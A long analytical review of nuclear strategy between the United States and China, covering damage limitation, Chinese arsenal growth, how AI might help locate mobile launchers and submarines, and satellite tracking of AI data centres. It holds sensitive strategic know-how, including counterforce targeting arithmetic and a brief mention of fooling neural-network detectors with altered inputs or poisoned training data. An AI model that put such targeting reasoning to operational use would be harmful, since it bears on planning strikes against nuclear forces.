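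Kroenig argues that the state with less to lose in a nuclear war can outlast its rival in a crisis, which suggests a larger benefit from damage limitation. Glaser and Fetter accept this reasoning but think it has little effect when about 20 warheads would still be launched at American cities. They also consider the argument that heavy spending on damage limitation would show China how much the United States values its allies, but reply that China might interpret the spending as hostility instead of resolve.

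Taiwan is the hardest case for Glaser and Fetter's argument against damage limitation. China could plausibly hope to invade or blockade the island, so the threat of nuclear escalation might add deterrence that conventional forces could not provide. They discount this benefit because they consider Taiwan a secondary interest for the United States and a vital one for China, which gives China the greater resolve. A reader who thinks the defence of Taiwan is vital to the United States could accept all of their calculations and still favour damage limitation.

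The remaining premise is that the attempt would make nuclear war more likely. As in a crisis with Russia, it would create pressure to fire early, to let field commanders launch without orders, or to strike before the other side disperses its forces. China would also see a programme to track its missiles as a sign of hostile intent, especially because the United States could protect its interests without one.

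Supporters of damage limitation can answer that some danger of escalation is useful. If China believed that a conventional war could never become nuclear, it would have less reason to avoid starting one. Glaser and Fetter think the confusion of a large war would create enough danger without any deliberate effort. They add that the extra pressure to escalate could not deter a war that grew out of a minor clash neither government expected to spread.

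Wu disputes the danger for a different reason. In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (Wu 2021), he examined three ways a conventional war might become nuclear by accident: China firing its missiles before it lost them, an unauthorized or accidental launch, and an American damage-limiting strike. He judged the overall risk extremely low if both sides took precautions and restrained their planning. His finding weakens Glaser and Fetter's premise about the current danger, but it doesn't refute their objection to a new American damage-limitation effort, because such an effort would abandon the restraint Wu's conclusion depends on.

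### How Chinese strategists think about retaliation

Blair and Chen argued in *China Security* that nuclear primacy meant little to Chinese leaders. China's doctrine was to strike only after being attacked, with a delayed and limited attack on soft targets. Mao Zedong believed that China was too large for anyone to conquer, with or without nuclear weapons, and his successors doubted that nuclear superiority could be turned into political power. China had kept its arsenal small even while both superpowers threatened it.

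Blair and Chen drew on Chinese scholars, including Li Bin and Sun Xiangli, and on the history of American threats. The United States considered using nuclear weapons against China during the Korean War in 1953, in the Taiwan crisis of 1954–1955, and before China's first nuclear test in 1964. It held back each time, partly because officials worried about how allies would react, how the Soviet Union might benefit, and how little they knew about where China's nuclear facilities were. These cases show that nuclear superiority did not lead to an attack, but they are weaker evidence that it gave the United States no leverage, because Blair and Chen list China's willingness to compromise among the reasons for American restraint.

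Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* gave this tradition a more precise form, arguing that China relied on "first strike uncertainty". China did not need to be certain that its missiles would survive, as long as no attacker could be confident of destroying them all. But the uncertainty has to be large enough. In 1969, the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear attack even though China already had nuclear weapons. According to Wu, the superpowers began to find Chinese retaliation credible only after China deployed the DF-3, an intermediate-range missile, in the mid-1970s, and China's own leaders were not confident of it until the mid-1980s.

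China can strengthen its deterrent by building more missiles, even if it does nothing to make each one safer. If it has 20 missiles and each has a 5 percent chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, one survives on average. But the attacker has a 36 percent chance of destroying all 20, which a desperate government might accept. If China has 100 equally vulnerable missiles, the attacker's chance of destroying them all falls below 1 percent.

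Wu said in a talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that China had accepted so much uncertainty because it trusted the nuclear taboo to restrain its enemies and cared more about political control of its weapons than about their survival. Central storage makes warheads hard for a rogue officer to use, but also harder to bring into action after an attack.

The best evidence of what Chinese specialists thought in the following decade comes from *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) by Cunningham and Fravel, two political scientists then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used doctrinal texts, more than 60 articles from a Chinese military journal, and interviews in Beijing, but could not interview the officers who plan or operate the nuclear forces. They described China's strategy as assured retaliation, which means keeping enough weapons to survive a first strike and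 inflict unacceptable damage. The Chinese military's doctrinal writings described only one kind of nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack.

Cunningham and Fravel found that Chinese analysts took American primacy seriously, although they called it "absolute security". The analysts considered missile defence the greatest threat to China's deterrent. They doubted that the American radars and interceptors in East Asia were meant only for North Korea, and some worried that the United States might combine missile defence with a first strike. The same combination alarmed Moscow, but it mattered more to China, which had far fewer missiles to overwhelm a defence.

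Chinese experts disagreed about how much a conventional attack threatened China's nuclear forces. In 2006 Blair and Chen wrote that accurate conventional weapons worried China more than nuclear primacy, because the United States could use them without breaking the nuclear taboo. Most of the experts Cunningham and Fravel studied doubted that such weapons could disarm China, mainly because the United States could not locate all of China's mobile or concealed missiles. A minority feared that American leaders might launch a conventional attack, betting that China would not respond with nuclear weapons.

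China had pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, so a conventional strike on its nuclear forces would make it choose whether to break that pledge. Its government reportedly decided what it would do but kept the decision secret so that the United States could not count on restraint. Cunningham and Fravel warned that this ambiguity could backfire. If Washington suspected that China would abandon its pledge in a crisis, it might plan for the conventional strike that China wanted to deter.

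Lieber and Press predicted in 2006 that American capabilities would push Russia and China towards larger forces and more offensive postures. Cunningham and Fravel expected China to add missiles and warheads but keep its strategy of assured retaliation. Their prediction of restraint looked reasonable in 2015, since about 40 Chinese missiles could reach the continental United States.

### What China has built since

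China has since expanded its nuclear arsenal much faster. CNAS (2022), a Washington research institute, projected that the stockpile would grow from an estimated 350 warheads in 2021 to between 620 and 1,250 by 2030. The US Defense Department estimated that China had a little over 600 in 2024, already close to the low projection for 2030, and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes the forces behind these numbers. China is adding 350 ICBM silos by the 2030s, including those in three large fields for solid-fuelled missiles, which don't need fuelling before launch. It has six Type 094 missile submarines, one of which is always on patrol, and a few bombers that may carry nuclear-armed missiles. Its three early-warning satellites are too few for a reliable launch-on-warning posture.

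CSIS applied Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a hypothetical force in 2035. It found that China could expect no silo-based missiles to survive an American nuclear strike in 2025, and two or three at most in 2035, even if it filled the new silos with armed missiles. China's submarines remain far noisier than American and Russian ones. Their new missile could not reach most of the United States from protected waters near China.

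In the model, the United States also has several chances to detect mobile launchers on their way to underground sites in a crisis. Few launchers would survive a peacetime attack. If American surveillance keeps improving, a strike in the 2030s on a larger force on high alert could leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. In 2016, when China's mobile force was much smaller, Glaser and Fetter estimated that about 20 warheads would survive and launch. The two estimates are close despite the growth in China's force because Glaser and Fetter assumed that China could hide its dispersed launchers, while CSIS assumed that the United States would find many of them.

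CSIS's result for the silos also depends on how many warheads the United States can spare. With perfect accuracy and 80 percent reliability, firing three warheads at each of the 350 new silos would leave about three missiles intact. That would take 1,050 warheads, about three-quarters of those on US ballistic missiles. CSIS thinks the United States would have to keep half of its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia. Holding back half of its missile warheads would leave fewer than two for each silo. About 16 silos would survive, and no missile warheads would be left for China's mobile launchers. The silos are therefore useful to China even though each one is an easy target. Leaving some empty would make little difference to the attacker unless it knew which ones.

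### Why China expanded its arsenal

Fear of American counterforce is a plausible motive for much of this programme. Talmadge (2019), in *The US-China Nuclear Relationship*, judged that China was modernizing its forces mainly to make them more survivable, and noted that Washington had long resisted acknowledging mutual vulnerability. CSIS finds the same aim in Chinese writings, along with growing concern about American non-nuclear weapons. Mobile missiles, submarine patrols and early-warning satellites make more sense for a country that expects an attack on its forces than for one that only wants a larger arsenal.

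The timing fits less well, because China was most vulnerable around 2000, when nearly all its long-range missiles were in silos, and it responded slowly. The huge silo fields appeared around 2021, after mobile missiles had already made China harder to disarm. Vulnerability alone can't explain this delay. By then China had more money, its relations with the United States were worse, and American missile defences and conventional weapons had improved.

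China may also want a larger arsenal for coercion. In two wargames that CNAS ran in 2022 about a war over Taiwan, the players representing China felt that a larger and more varied arsenal gave them a secure second-strike capability and also let them threaten or use nuclear weapons in a limited way (CNAS 2023). American players can't show what Chinese leaders intend, but the exercises do show that deterrence and coercion are hard to separate as motives, because a government that no longer fears a disarming strike is freer to make nuclear threats. Other experts cited by CSIS attribute the silos to a wish for great-power status or for nuclear superiority.

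China's peacetime habits suggest that it does not urgently fear a surprise attack. The most direct way to protect its mobile missiles would be to keep some of them in the field with their warheads, as Russia does. CSIS finds that few would survive a peacetime strike unless China changes how it disperses them. Either China's leaders still value political control more than the missiles' survival, or they expect a warning before any attack. Fear of American counterforce in a crisis, combined with missile defence, better explains why China improved its forces than why it enlarged them. Lieber and Press were right that China would build a larger force, but the record doesn't show that American primacy was the main cause.

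### Lessons from the attacks on Iran and Russia

Two campaigns in June 2025 gave analysts new evidence about attacks on strategic forces. In Operation Rising Lion, Israel used years of intelligence work, drones smuggled into Iran and precision strikes to attack Iranian missile launchers. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and later waves contained only tens of missiles each. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers, which took 18 months to prepare, hit about 40 aircraft. Some experts think it damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's usable strategic bombers.

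CSIS considers the Israeli campaign a better guide than the failed Scud hunt of 1991, because Israel had prepared for years and had much more at stake. The campaign supports Long and Green's argument that a determined attacker can find mobile missiles if it studies them in advance. But even by Israel's own count, two-thirds of the launchers survived. Destroying a third of them was a great success against conventional missiles, which do limited damage and which Israel could try to intercept. The same rate against nuclear missiles would fall far short of damage limitation, let alone primacy.

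An attack on China would also be harder. CSIS notes that the United States could not count on controlling the air over China, which it would need to do to keep aircraft or drones waiting above a search area. U.S. conventional cruise missiles might run short in a war and could not reach the silo fields deep inland. CSIS concludes that damage limitation would remain very difficult and that trying to exploit China's weaknesses would be dangerous.

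The attacks could still lead China to expand its arsenal further, since they show what an enemy can do with drones and good intelligence. China already regards Golden Dome as an American attempt to gain absolute security. CSIS suggests that the United States protect its own bombers and missile silos with better shelters and short-range defences. These would make American forces harder to destroy but could not stop Chinese retaliation against cities, so they would give Beijing less reason to fear for its deterrent.

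## What AI could add to the search for nuclear forces

Estimates of how many Chinese missiles would survive an American attack differ largely because they make different assumptions about whether the United States could find launchers that had left their garrisons. Artificial intelligence (AI) could make these launchers easier to find in three ways. It can sort images and intercepted signals faster than people can, combine many weak signals into a track of one moving vehicle or submarine, and could speed up the invention of new sensors and weapons. Researchers have published measured results for sorting images. The evidence for combining signals is thinner, and the claims about faster invention are forecasts.

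### Sorting images

The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepts than its analysts can review, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. He added that software could learn to recognize China's launchers from the many pictures of them on parade in Beijing.

One public test of such software looked for air defences rather than nuclear missiles. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020), Cannaday, Davis and colleagues trained a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, on 101 Chinese missile sites. They then used it to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China that contained 16 other known sites. The program narrowed 19.7 million overlapping pieces of satellite imagery to 354 candidate locations, including all 16 sites. Checking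 the roughly 2,100 candidates from an earlier program had taken about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than a traditional search by eye.

Sixteen sites are a small sample. A program that found only 83 percent of such sites on average would have a 5 percent chance of finding all 16. The sites are also large, fixed and distinctively laid out, unlike a missile launcher on a forest road. Cannaday and colleagues trained a separate detector for the launch vehicles. When they tested it on images that included similar objects, it recognized 97.5 percent of the launchers and wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of the images without one. But these were air-defence launchers at known missile sites, so the result is little evidence of how well a detector would find nuclear launchers in hiding.

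Even a much lower error rate can produce mostly false alarms when the targets are rare. Suppose a program searches a million image tiles for 100 launchers, finds them all, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the tiles. It raises 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 11 is real. An attacker that fired one warhead at every alarm would use 1,100, equal to about four-fifths of the warheads on US ballistic missiles. At the false-alarm rate of Cannaday and colleagues' launcher detector, the program would raise about 6,300 false alarms.

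People can check the alarms before anyone fires. At the pace of the earlier study, checking 1,000 alarms would take about 20 minutes, which is fast enough for missile bases. But a launcher driving at 50 km/h would be 17 km away by then. To follow moving launchers, the program would have to search the tiles repeatedly, and doing so every five minutes would raise 288,000 false alarms a day. The attacker would need many analysts, or a second program good enough to replace them.

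Computing speed is a smaller obstacle. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a system that searched 119,000 square kilometres for fracking wells in two hours, using detection programs that find more than 90 percent of their targets. A launcher could drive 100 km in that time, but the system's speed rises in proportion to the number of processors, so 20 times as many would cut the search to six minutes. The limit would then be how often a satellite or drone passed overhead. Both studies are from 2020 and today's programs are probably better, but better software wouldn't make those passes more frequent.

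### Combining weak signals

A second type of sensor can remove most of the false alarms. The rule for combining evidence is:

odds that a launcher is there = odds beforehand × strength of first signal × strength of second signal

The strength of a signal is how many times more often it appears when a launcher is present than when there is none. If a search area is divided into a million tiles and contains 100 launchers, the odds that a given tile holds one are about 1 to 10,000. An image detector that flags every launcher and 0.1 percent of the empty tiles has a strength of 1,000, which raises the odds for a flagged tile to 1 to 10. If a radio intercept from the same tile has a strength of 100, the odds become 10 to 1. An attacker might fire on the two signals together but not on either alone.

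The multiplication is valid only if the signals' errors are independent. A fuel tanker may look like a launcher in a photograph but is unlikely to transmit like one, whereas a decoy designed to imitate a launcher might do both. Requiring several signals also means missing more launchers. If each of two sensors detects 95 percent of them, only about 90 percent will show up on both, and a sensor that relies on radio transmissions will miss a crew that keeps radio silence.

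Cannaday and colleagues demonstrated a limited form of this. Their software looked for launch pads, missiles and vehicles near each candidate site, which cut the errors by more than 85 percent without losing any of the 16 real sites. That would leave at most about 50 of the 338 false candidates. All of these clues came from satellite photographs, but to track a launcher, software would have to combine photographs, radar images and intercepts that arrive at different times while the launcher keeps moving. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues thought machine learning could in principle help with this, but warned that a disarming strike needs the results in real time.

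An attacker would need a less complete track if its weapons were already nearby. Pranay Vaddi, former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, suggested in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a conventional weapon loitering in the region could hit a mobile launcher sooner than any American nuclear weapon could. The loitering weapon would still have to survive Russian or Chinese air defences while it waited.

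### Inventing and building new systems

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to help more with engineering than with analyzing images. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but far too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. A state with a large lead in AI could then build satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors on a scale its rival could not match.

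His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out what the other side spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. The defender would have the advantage if the interceptor cost only $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold fall in price, and he forecasts a tenfold one. After a tenfold fall, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and cheap decoys would give the advantage back to the side with the missiles.

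Pimpale's figures for two American rocket companies also make a tenfold fall in costs look difficult. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration for about 21 percent, and production for the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI made research, development and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that production involves a lot of office work too, and that the price of many components mostly reflects testing and research. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. That answer is plausible for small electronic components but less so for rocket engines and launches.

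Faster design would speed up only part of a programme. Pimpale accepts in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that progress would eventually depend on how quickly people could run experiments. If testing and construction take half of a programme's time and AI does the rest ten times faster, the whole programme finishes less than twice as fast.

### Submarines and the transparent ocean

Seawater blocks radar and radio almost completely, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy described how AI might make the ocean "transparent". AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors that sense a steel hull's effect on the earth's magnetic field, and satellites that use radar to search for faint wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could patrol continuously to fill gaps in coverage.

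AI could help most by letting each sensor pick out a submarine's sound from farther away. The smallest number of sensors that can cover an area of ocean is roughly:

sensors needed ≈ area ÷ (π × detection range²)

Covering 25 million square kilometres of ocean would take about eight million sensors with a range of 1 km, but only about 80,000 with a range of 10 km. Doubling the range cuts the number of sensors needed by three-quarters. But submarines are becoming quieter and shipping is making the oceans noisier, so software has to improve just to keep the range from shrinking.

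Satellites have different limits. Pimpale writes that radar can detect a submarine's wake under certain conditions, and that some types of lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. But water absorbs light quickly. If the light loses half its strength every 25 metres, a pulse that travels down 200 metres and back is halved 16 times, which leaves about 1/65,000 of it, before counting the light that the submarine doesn't reflect. If it halves every 10 metres, as it might in murkier water, about a trillionth is left. Software can extract a faint signal from noise only if some of the light returns to the satellite.

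Pimpale acknowledges that satellites would reveal submarines only for a time, and that only underwater drones could follow them continuously. Winter-Levy objects that most such drones have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances. Better batteries and autonomy could help with endurance. American submarines sometimes followed Soviet ones out of port during the Cold War, and a drone that did the same wouldn't have to search the open ocean for its target.

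The size of the ocean protects mainly American submarines, which can reach the open Atlantic and Pacific directly. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay nearer home, and only about 3,000 sensors with a range of 10 km could cover a protected area of a million square kilometres. An attacker would have to install them in waters that the defender patrols, where the defender could remove them, jam them or confuse them by broadcasting recordings of submarines. Russia and China could also lay their own sensors there to detect intruders. The main protection for their submarines is therefore control of nearby waters, which AI affects less directly than it affects the search.

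Specialists disagree about how long submarines will stay hidden. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years and beyond. In ChinaTalk, Vaddi said transparent oceans were not close. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, replied that the United States couldn't count on hiding such large objects even for the next 5 to 10 years, because AI needs much less signal to find them. He relied on general progress in detection technology and did not explain how a sensor would get around the limits on light, radar and sound. He still has good reason to worry about a shorter period than Stefanick does, because governments plan submarine programmes 30 to 50 years ahead, and a class designed now has to stay hidden long after any forecast becomes unreliable.

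### Everything at once

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude, in a Foreign Affairs article and again in the interview, that AI will probably not end MAD. An attacker could try to destroy a rival's weapons, cut the links its leaders use to order a launch, or intercept whatever they launch. AI might help with each of these, but finding most of the launchers is no use if one submarine escapes. The attacker would have to overcome submarines, mobile missiles, silos and command systems in the same few minutes, without a rehearsal.

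The arithmetic supports them if success means finding every launcher. The table assumes that a state has 100 mobile launchers and that the attacker locates each one independently of the others.

| Chance of locating each launcher | Chance of locating all 100 | Chance of missing no more than two |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.6 percent | 12 percent |
| 99 percent | 37 percent | 92 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent | More than 99.9 percent |

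Even the last row covers only the launchers. If the attacker also had a 90 percent chance of sinking every submarine and a 90 percent chance of destroying the silos before they fired, its chance of complete success would be about 73 percent.

The table also shows that the odds depend heavily on how success is defined. With a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, an attacker who must destroy them all will probably fail, but one who can tolerate two survivors will probably succeed, at least against the launchers. Supporters of MAD and supporters of damage limitation disagree about which definition to use, and Winter-Levy acknowledged this dispute and called it political rather than technological. A president who expected a nuclear attack anyway might well accept the odds in the last column.

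Their strongest argument is that no attacker could be confident enough in a disarming strike, because nobody can test one. Lalwani asked whether a president who was told that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese weapon would simply believe it. Her doubt is well founded for the strike itself, but an attacker can test its tracking in peacetime by predicting where launchers will be and checking the predictions against another source. About 3,000 independent checks without a miss would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the system locates at least 99.9 percent of the launchers it is checked against.

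These checks can't cover launchers that the attacker has never detected by any means. They also measure only peacetime behaviour, and a state might keep some hiding places and decoys in reserve for a crisis. The attacker could therefore become highly confident in a strike on a rival that kept to its routine, but would still have little confidence in one on a rival that had dispersed its forces. This fits Pimpale's view, in the longer essay, that a disarming strike would be most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime, because only a few submarines would then be in unknown places.

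Command systems are hard to disable for reasons that have little to do with finding them. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, the American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some states' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. Winter-Levy considered cyberattacks the most plausible but also the most uncertain way for AI to make a difference. An intruder would need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, would risk discovery the whole time, and could test its malware only on a model of those networks.

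An attack on the command system could help disarm a rival even if it only delayed retaliation. Winter-Levy accepted that it might give the attacker time to track the remaining launchers and submarines. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, suggests that a few minutes or hours of confusion would make it less necessary to destroy everything at once. The essay still calls it unlikely that an attacker could disarm a rival by finding and destroying its weapons, but considers success plausible if missile defences stop the weapons that survive. Pimpale also writes that missile defence makes the whole scheme viable. Those who worry most about AI therefore agree with the sceptics that better detection would not be enough on its own.

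*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* and Pimpale differ on whether the defences are achievable. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors, which by that estimate could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together, but fewer if the missiles were modern ones with faster engines. That might be enough to stop the missiles left after a nearly successful first strike. But the system would take years to build, and other countries would see the satellites being launched.

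### AI as a tool of deception

The defender can use AI too. Edward Geist, in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it doesn't make retaliatory forces vulnerable. One possibility is what he calls "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025), in a review of the same name, describes as deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks against radar. Geist argues that total awareness of the battlefield is unattainable because reasoning under uncertainty has basic limits. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* concludes from this that AI might help nuclear deterrence survive.

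A defender can undermine sensor fusion with decoys. In the earlier example, a photograph and a radio intercept together raised the odds of a real launcher to 10 to 1. If the defender places 1,000 decoys that look and transmit like launchers, both sensors will flag them, and the odds that a flagged object is real will fall to 1 to 10, however sharp the images are. The defender could also interfere with the software. Horowitz and colleagues explained in 2019 that carefully altered inputs can make a neural network misidentify an object with high confidence, and that false training data can teach it the wrong thing. No complete solution was known at the time.

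But the defender can't reliably test its decoys either, because it doesn't know which sensors the attacker is using or what the attacker's software has learned. An attacker that has watched a missile unit for years may notice that some "launchers" never refuel. Geist's argument shows more convincingly that an attacker will remain uncertain than that a defender will feel safe. A defender that doesn't feel safe may act dangerously even if its decoys are working.

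Geist also argues that some of the search problems may be impossible to compute even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. The case for deception doesn't depend on Geist's claim, because a defender with good decoys only needs to leave enough doubt to make an attack unattractive.

### Whether progress could outrun countermeasures

The opposing camp's best argument is that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could outpace its rival's defenses. Pimpale's longer essay estimates that such a state could break out of MAD in two to five years and would answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next one. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that relative speed is critical, because "windows of vulnerability" would open if AI turned into military advantage faster than rivals adapted. They think governments should take this possibility seriously even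 if it seems improbable.

Many countermeasures to tracking are quick and simple, though, and a state can build decoys or disperse its launchers without advanced AI. The attacker also needs time to turn a technical lead into a weapon. Its armed forces have to test new systems, train people to use them and revise their plans, all without alarming the target.

The size of the lead matters as well. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If it stayed that short, China would have AI as good as the system the attacker started with long before a two-to-five-year programme was finished. He thinks the lead could grow, because companies may guard their secrets better and because AI could help develop its successors. His argument therefore depends on a much larger lead than the current one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that China could use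 its own AI to protect its deterrent, but that Russia is more exposed in the long run, because it can't compete in AI and so couldn't use the time it would gain.

Better software could nevertheless make a rival's nuclear forces temporarily vulnerable without warning. A rival can see new satellites or underwater sensors and start preparing, but it can't see that the United States has learned to extract more from data it already collects. Winter-Levy considered this one of the more worrying possibilities. The defender's easiest protection is to vary its routines and disperse its forces before it has any evidence of a breakthrough. This works less well for submarines than for mobile launchers, whose routines can change within days, because a navy can't quickly replace boats that turn out to be too noisy.

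### Fear before the capability exists

A government that fears for its deterrent has to act on a forecast, because new missiles and submarines take years to build and the attacker's software is secret. It will tend to assume the worst, since it could lose its deterrent if it fails to prepare for a breakthrough, whereas preparing for one that never comes wastes money.

Chinese specialists made this argument in a 2018 Tsinghua University report, which Saalman (2026) describes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They wrote that AI could be dangerous without destroying the basis of deterrence, because weakening the credibility of retaliation would be enough. They thought American work on tracking mobile launchers had already increased Chinese and Russian fears. They proposed attacking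 the enemy's sensors, fooling its software and using strategic deception, but warned that such measures could cause accidental escalation, and that leaders might come to believe they had to attack early or lose.

The same report contained a more hopeful argument that, where governments distrust each other, better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information about what the other side was doing. This is convincing for early warning, where a false alarm could start a war. It is much less convincing for launcher tracking, because states fear a rival knowing where their launchers are, even though that knowledge reassures the rival.

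Fear of a disarming strike can also change how a state uses AI in its own forces. Horowitz (2026) tentatively concludes that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed. A state that expects to lose its weapons within minutes, for example, has more reason to automate its warning system. Even a mistaken belief that AI improves counterforce would be enough to produce these reactions, and in 2019 Horowitz and colleagues thought automation was more likely to "be seen to enable" better counterforce than actually to enable it.

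Governments have promised to keep humans in control of weapons, but these promises don't limit the use of AI to look for another country's nuclear forces. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human involved in every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control that decision. Saalman notes that a Chinese policy paper of November 2025 returned to a vaguer promise of human control over "relevant weapon systems". She also found that the United States publishes by far the most about AI and its nuclear forces, with China a distant second, while India's official documents hardly discuss the subject.

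A limit of that kind would be hard to negotiate. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that in calmer times states might agree not to threaten one another's missile submarines. But American strategy calls for attacking an enemy's nuclear forces if a nuclear war begins, so the United States would not want to give up an advantage in finding them. He also thought even a 10 percent increase in the risk to American submarines might change how the United States deployed its nuclear forces. Russia and China have reason to react to smaller increases because their submarines are easier to find.

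## Whether a rival AI project can be found

The largest AI computing sites cover several square kilometres and can't move, so the search for a rival's AI project starts out much easier than the search for mobile launchers or submarines.

An AI project includes data centres, where its models train and run, model weights, which are the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model, and researchers with their know-how. A rival would most want to learn how close the project was to a breakthrough, but the evidence for that may exist only in internal test results. Locating a data centre doesn't reveal what runs in it, because the same chips can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next, with no visible change outside the building.

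### Why the largest sites are conspicuous

*What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI, describes OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. When complete, the site will use about as much electricity as Seattle, cover 3.5 square kilometres and cost about $32 billion. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. A workforce like this comes from many organizations and is hard to vet, so Epoch thinks a project of this size would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was.

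The cooling equipment is the easiest part of an AI data centre to see from above. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and a two-metre rack of AI chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Air conditioning can't remove that much heat, so the data centre needs rows of large chillers or cooling towers outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that this equipment, together with backup generators and an electrical substation, distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

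Epoch's researchers usually learn of a site from the press, a company announcement or a permit before they look for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for newly cleared land and identified the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that aerial photographs of xAI's first Colossus site showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for only 15.

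Chip purchases can also be traced. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, led Epoch AI's power ranking in September 2026 at about 946 megawatts (MW). By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first at about 1,037 MW, Colossus 2 second, and Abilene third at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

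Chinese sites are visible too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Epoch used the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images to infer that buildings had started operating, and in one case it also used cars parked in front. It estimates that the campus now has 170 MW of power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard unit. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Some Chinese plans become public even earlier. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays Bloomberg's description of a site of about 1,000 MW that could begin operating partially in late 2027 or early 2028.

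### How the estimates are made and how far they can be wrong

Epoch estimates a site's computing power mainly by counting its cooling equipment:

power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. A unit's cooling capacity depends on its type and on the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch then divides the electrical power available for computing by the power that each chip and its share of the server need. If Epoch doesn't know the type of chip, it infers it from what the owner was buying at the time.

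According to manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the model's figure. In practice, Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2 that means a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW, so New Carlisle may not be larger. Misidentifying equipment can cause a bigger error. Epoch once calculated 1,500 MW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

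These errors matter for comparing two countries' computing power, but much less for finding a site. A satellite image gives a building's position almost exactly, even if the estimate of its power is wrong by half.

Epoch's database covers about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and has trouble finding those below 100 MW, so the rest is not necessarily hidden. An intelligence agency has its own satellites, intercepts and spies, so it should be able to find more than Epoch, a small institute that relies on public sources.

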